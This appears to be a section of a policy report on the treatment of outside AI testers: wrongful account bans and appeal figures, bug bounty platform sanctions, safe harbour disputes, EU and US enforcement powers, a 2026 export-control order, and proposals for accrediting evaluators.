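Most public accounts of wrongly banned testers come from the testers themselves. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*, a PhD candidate who studies language model security described losing an account over "Cyber Abuse". The candidate wrote that OpenAI's staff admitted by email some hours later that they had issued a warning incorrectly, but that the account stayed locked. An OpenAI representative then moved the case to a private support ticket, so the public thread doesn't show how it ended.

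Other users reported less success. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a developer said OpenAI had deactivated an account on 21 June 2026 after a team tested the security of its own app, and that OpenAI later rejected an appeal. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter attributed a ban to having pasted in the résumés of candidates for hacking jobs. OpenAI may have had reasons that these users left out.

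Some mistakes are easier to confirm. According to Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), a technical fault caused OpenAI to suspend some accounts wrongly on 5 June 2026, and full recovery took less than three hours. These suspensions did not reflect a judgement about testing.

A tester's findings can also lead an AI company to suspend someone else's access. In November 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the maker of an AI teddy bear, after a safety group found that the toy gave dangerous answers to children. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that OpenAI later restored the company's access.

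Anthropic publishes figures on appeals, but doesn't separate testers from other users.

| Period | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), the third from Anthropic's next report, and the last from *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, so the rise in appeals is unsurprising. The higher success rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became more willing to correct them.

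The figures don't show how many bans were wrong. In the latest period, users filed only about one appeal for every 29 bans, and people who know they broke the rules may not bother to appeal. The reasons for the bans also range from policy violations to opening an account in an unsupported country.

Social media companies reverse a far larger share of the decisions that users contest than Anthropic does. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that online platforms in the EU overturned about 30% of 165 million contested moderation decisions. Many of those decisions concerned a single post, so Anthropic's lower rate does not prove that its appeals are unfair.

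### How bounty platforms punish testers

HackerOne and its competitor Bugcrowd publish their penalties, so their enforcement is more predictable than that of most developers. HackerOne sets a sequence of sanctions for each offence. Bugcrowd's *Platform Behavior Standards* use a points system in which one point brings a coaching message, two a warning, three a final warning, four a temporary suspension and five a ban.

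| Conduct | HackerOne | Bugcrowd |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or disruptive testing | Educational notice, three warnings, 12-month ban, permanent ban | 1 point |
| Large numbers of poor reports | Final warning, 12-month ban, permanent ban; covers misuse of AI | 2 points for mass duplicates |
| Publishing a flaw without permission | Final warning, permanent ban | 4 points |
| Extortion | Permanent ban | 4 points for a threat |
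| Getting round a ban | Permanent ban | 5 points |

Both platforms penalise a first unauthorised publication more harshly than a first case of unsafe testing. HackerOne's standard response to a first offence would be an educational notice if the hospital's researcher crashed the booking system, but a final warning if the researcher published a finding that the hospital had rejected. This order seems wrong for patients, although it protects the companies that pay the platform. HackerOne treats its published sanctions as a minimum and can impose a heavier penalty in a serious case, but it may also reduce them.

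An organisation that uses HackerOne can separately ban a tester from its own programme. A banned tester can still comment on old reports but cannot submit new ones.

In its guide for testers, HackerOne promises to assume good intent, investigate fully and, where appropriate, hear from everyone involved. Its warnings count for 12 months. HackerOne enforces its code at its "sole discretion", and the code sets out no appeal against a sanction. Bugcrowd calls its decisions final but lets testers discuss them through a support ticket, and a banned tester can ask for reinstatement after a year. Huntr, which specialises in AI software, has a *Community Code of Conduct* under which people who join its online community agree to accept the moderators' decisions.

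### When a developer breaks its promise

The hospital might adopt HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research and still threaten to sue the researcher. In that case, HackerOne's *Community Member Terms and Conditions* (2026) require the researcher to first try to settle the dispute with help from HackerOne's mediation team. If that fails, the researcher can bring a claim against the hospital but has agreed not to hold HackerOne responsible.

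HackerOne offers mediation when an organisation doesn't honour a commitment on its programme page, for example by removing a system from the scope after receiving a report about it. A broken safe harbour commitment should qualify too. But the mediators work for HackerOne, which is paid by organisations like the hospital. They help the two sides talk, and can do less if the organisation doesn't also pay HackerOne to sort its incoming reports. HackerOne's safe harbour guidance names no independent person to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith.

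A court is independent, and a written promise is most useful there as a defence. If the hospital sued, the researcher could argue that the hospital had authorised the test and that the researcher had relied on the promise. Suing the hospital over the promise would be harder. The researcher would probably have to show that the promise was legally binding and that breaking it caused a loss, and the legal fees could easily exceed any compensation.

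A developer that closes a researcher's account may not have broken any promise, since most safe harbours protect only against legal action. The researcher can appeal to the developer or publicise the case.

Evaluators who get access under the EU's Code of Practice are somewhat better placed, because they can tell the AI Office if a developer retaliates. But the AI Act gives the formal right to complain to companies that build products on a model, not to evaluators. For example, the supplier of a hospital chatbot could file a complaint about the model's developer. A scientific panel can also alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

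### What regulators can do to developers

The EU's AI Office can demand information from a developer and evaluate its model, including to investigate a systemic risk. For an evaluation, it can ask for access through the API or other technical means, including the source code. The European Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission's power to fine these developers began on 2 August 2026, a year after their duties did. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, gives misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a required measure. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

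Breaking the voluntary Code of Practice doesn't automatically lead to a fine, but the Commission must consider a developer's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. Models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply with the Act by August 2027.

American penalties are much smaller. In California, only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, which depends on the seriousness of the violation and is limited to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making certain false statements about risk and not following the company's own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum is 0.2% of revenue, so delaying a release to finish a promised test might cost more than the penalty. Outside testers can't sue under these provisions, but employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger can bring their own claims.

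New York's Attorney General will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Illinois, the yearly audit should make violations easier to prove. A Connecticut case would be about retaliation against a whistleblower, not poor testing. Companies covered by the Illinois or Connecticut law should check that law for the enforcer and maximum penalty, which may differ from California's.

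It is unclear whether the AI Office, California or Connecticut has used any of these powers over testing. New York and Illinois can't have done so, because their laws aren't yet in force.

### An order that followed a test

In June 2026, a US order cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models after researchers at Amazon reported a problem with one of them, Fable 5. The government used export controls, not a law on AI testing. According to Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*, which cites Reuters, the Commerce Department's letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Anthropic needed a licence to give foreign nationals access, even inside the United States.

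Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that, besides Amazon's finding, officials' worries about Chinese access to Mythos were a reason for the restriction. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse it, arguing that other leading models also had the flaw Amazon found, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

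The government later lifted the controls. Bright Defense notes that the government never published an order specific to these models and didn't disclose the standard of evidence or any appeal process. An outside tester therefore couldn't tell what kind of finding would lead to such an order, and a developer couldn't tell what would get it withdrawn.

### Should a neutral body decide?

A neutral body could review disputes over banned testers, as Longpre and colleagues suggested in 2024. The EU already has something similar for social media. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent organisation, reviews account suspensions on Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The report lists no AI developer, and the centre's decisions don't bind the platforms under EU law.

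Some AI users in the EU may have a similar route. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says users can challenge certain moderation decisions internally and mentions out-of-court settlement. The letter covers ChatGPT but doesn't list the API, which many testers use.

An outside reviewer could look at a tester's written authorisation and ask the developer to justify the ban. The main objections are that Anthropic alone received 398,000 appeals in six months, far too many for a small expert panel, and that it wouldn't want to explain its filters to a possible attacker. A panel could accept only appeals from testers who had written authorisation before the ban, and examine the filter's evidence in confidence. If 1% of Anthropic's appeals qualified, the panel would still have about 4,000 cases to review every six months. The account could stay restricted during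 the review, so an impostor would gain nothing by appealing.

Accreditation would help clients and regulators judge whether an evaluator is competent and independent, which is otherwise hard to tell. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates at several levels, with endorsements for specialities. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

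Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* makes a similar case using interviews with people at assurance firms. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, would build accreditation first, because clients can't tell which firms can do the work. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, argues that assessors need supervision because a client paying for its own assessment will always raise doubts about impartiality. Although these firms could gain business from an official credential, the problem they describe is real.

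The strongest reason for caution is that there is little agreement on what an accredited evaluator should be able to do. Brown says there are still no firm standards for how much testing is enough, and that repeatable tests of AI agents are very difficult. An early accreditation scheme might therefore reward well-kept paperwork, or whatever methods the largest firms already use. It could also shut out people like the hospital's researcher, who has relevant skills but no company. Separate credentials for individuals, based partly on practical tests, would reduce that risk. Evaluators would also need to know who is liable if a system they approved later causes harm, a question Fathom describes as almost entirely unresolved.

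Accreditation could begin with conflicts of interest, record-keeping and the handling of dangerous findings, where other professions already have workable rules. Standards for technical skill could follow as test methods settle. In June, Anthropic brought in a well-known security researcher to assess Amazon's concerns, and Axios reported that the administration then portrayed the researcher as a "radical Democrat". Even under a limited scheme, officials might have found it harder to dismiss an accredited evaluator whom neither company had chosen.
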